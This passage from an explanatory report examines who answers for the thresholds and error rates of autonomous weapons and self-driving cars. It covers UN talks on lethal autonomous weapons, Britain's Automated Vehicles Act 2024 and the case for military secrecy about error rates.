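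The directive may be revised. In June 2026, President Trump told the military and national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). According to Just Security, a White House memorandum, apparently the same order, gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. That period would have ended in about September, but no new version appears to have come out by early December.

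In United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus on September 4, 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report covers a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Patriot in automatic mode can do this. The analysis, by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, warns that in a network of sensors and weapons, the parts of the "system" may change from one engagement to the next. The F/A-18 was lost in such a network, where two batteries and a command center passed a false track between them, and it would be hard to say in advance who was responsible for the threshold there.

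An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says states should test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators in their limits, reduce automation bias (people's tendency to trust a computer too much) and keep every weapon under a responsible chain of command. People remain responsible because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". But the draft does not specify who in the chain answers for a setting or include a duty to disclose error rates. It does require states to investigate incidents internally if they may have broken the laws of war. Shooting down an ally by mistake generally doesn't break those laws, so this duty might not have covered either Patriot loss.

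The provision closest to an error-rate rule required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. Negotiators dropped it from the December draft, and in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked them to restore it. A similar provision had returned by July, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). To comply, a state would have to measure how often a weapon errs, but it would not have to publish the result. The experts weakened the text before adopting it in September, and Türkiye said, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to human control create no new legal standard.

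The report is not binding. A review conference in Geneva in November was supposed to decide whether to turn it into a treaty, and most states backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and how both countries weakened the text. On November 21 the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Because the convention works by consensus, either country can block a stricter version. Both countries argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March.

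Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in assigning responsibility. Before a car can count as self-driving, the government must authorize it, and a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must take responsibility for how it drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat cannot be prosecuted for its driving, but must take over when the car properly signals them to. The company and a named senior individual can face criminal charges if the company withholds or falsifies safety information, with higher penalties if someone is killed or seriously injured. The act also provides for independent inspectors to investigate crashes and makes it an offense to mislead the public into thinking a car can drive itself.

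The act holds self-driving cars to the safety standard of a "careful and competent" human driver and requires the government to monitor how authorized cars perform. Like the American braking standard, it leaves the false-alarm rate to the manufacturer. It also doesn't require companies to publish how often their cars brake unnecessarily or miss a hazard, though regulations can make them share data with the authorities. The act would not have protected Vasquez, because it counts a car as self-driving only if nobody has to watch the road ready to intervene. That excludes both Uber's test car and Tesla's FSD (Supervised). People who must supervise an unfinished system are in the weakest position, yet they still carry the driver's responsibility. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

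### The case for secrecy

Armed forces have a real reason to hide their thresholds. An enemy who knew the speed or angle at which a system classifies a radar track as a missile could design a missile that stays just below it. Overall error rates could also help an enemy. He could infer from a high false-alarm rate that cheap decoys might use up expensive interceptors, and from a high miss rate for slow drones that he should send those. Israel's comptroller withheld his air-defense audit on security grounds.

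This argument applies to publishing error rates, but not to what a military tells its own people. The Army withheld its test results from the crews who needed them, and the Gettysburg's watch team did not know that its identification system was broken. The crews' ignorance did not deceive an enemy in either case. A military could also show error rates to allied pilots, test evaluators and legislators with security clearances without publishing them.

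Some facts are also safe to publish. The British inquiry reported that Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad but did not disclose them, and Israel announced the direction in which it had moved its alerts. In his evidence to the British Parliament, Watts cites a briefing the United States gave at the UN talks about a gun system that defends bases against rockets. It explained how the work is divided between the system and its operators. Britain's principles for military AI call for as much openness as national security allows.

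The military's argument for secrecy does not apply to carmakers, because pedestrians do not try to exploit a car's blind spots. Carmakers object to disclosure mainly because error rates could help competitors and plaintiffs. This is a weaker reason for secrecy, because the people outside the car never agreed to the risk and have no other way to find out how large it is.
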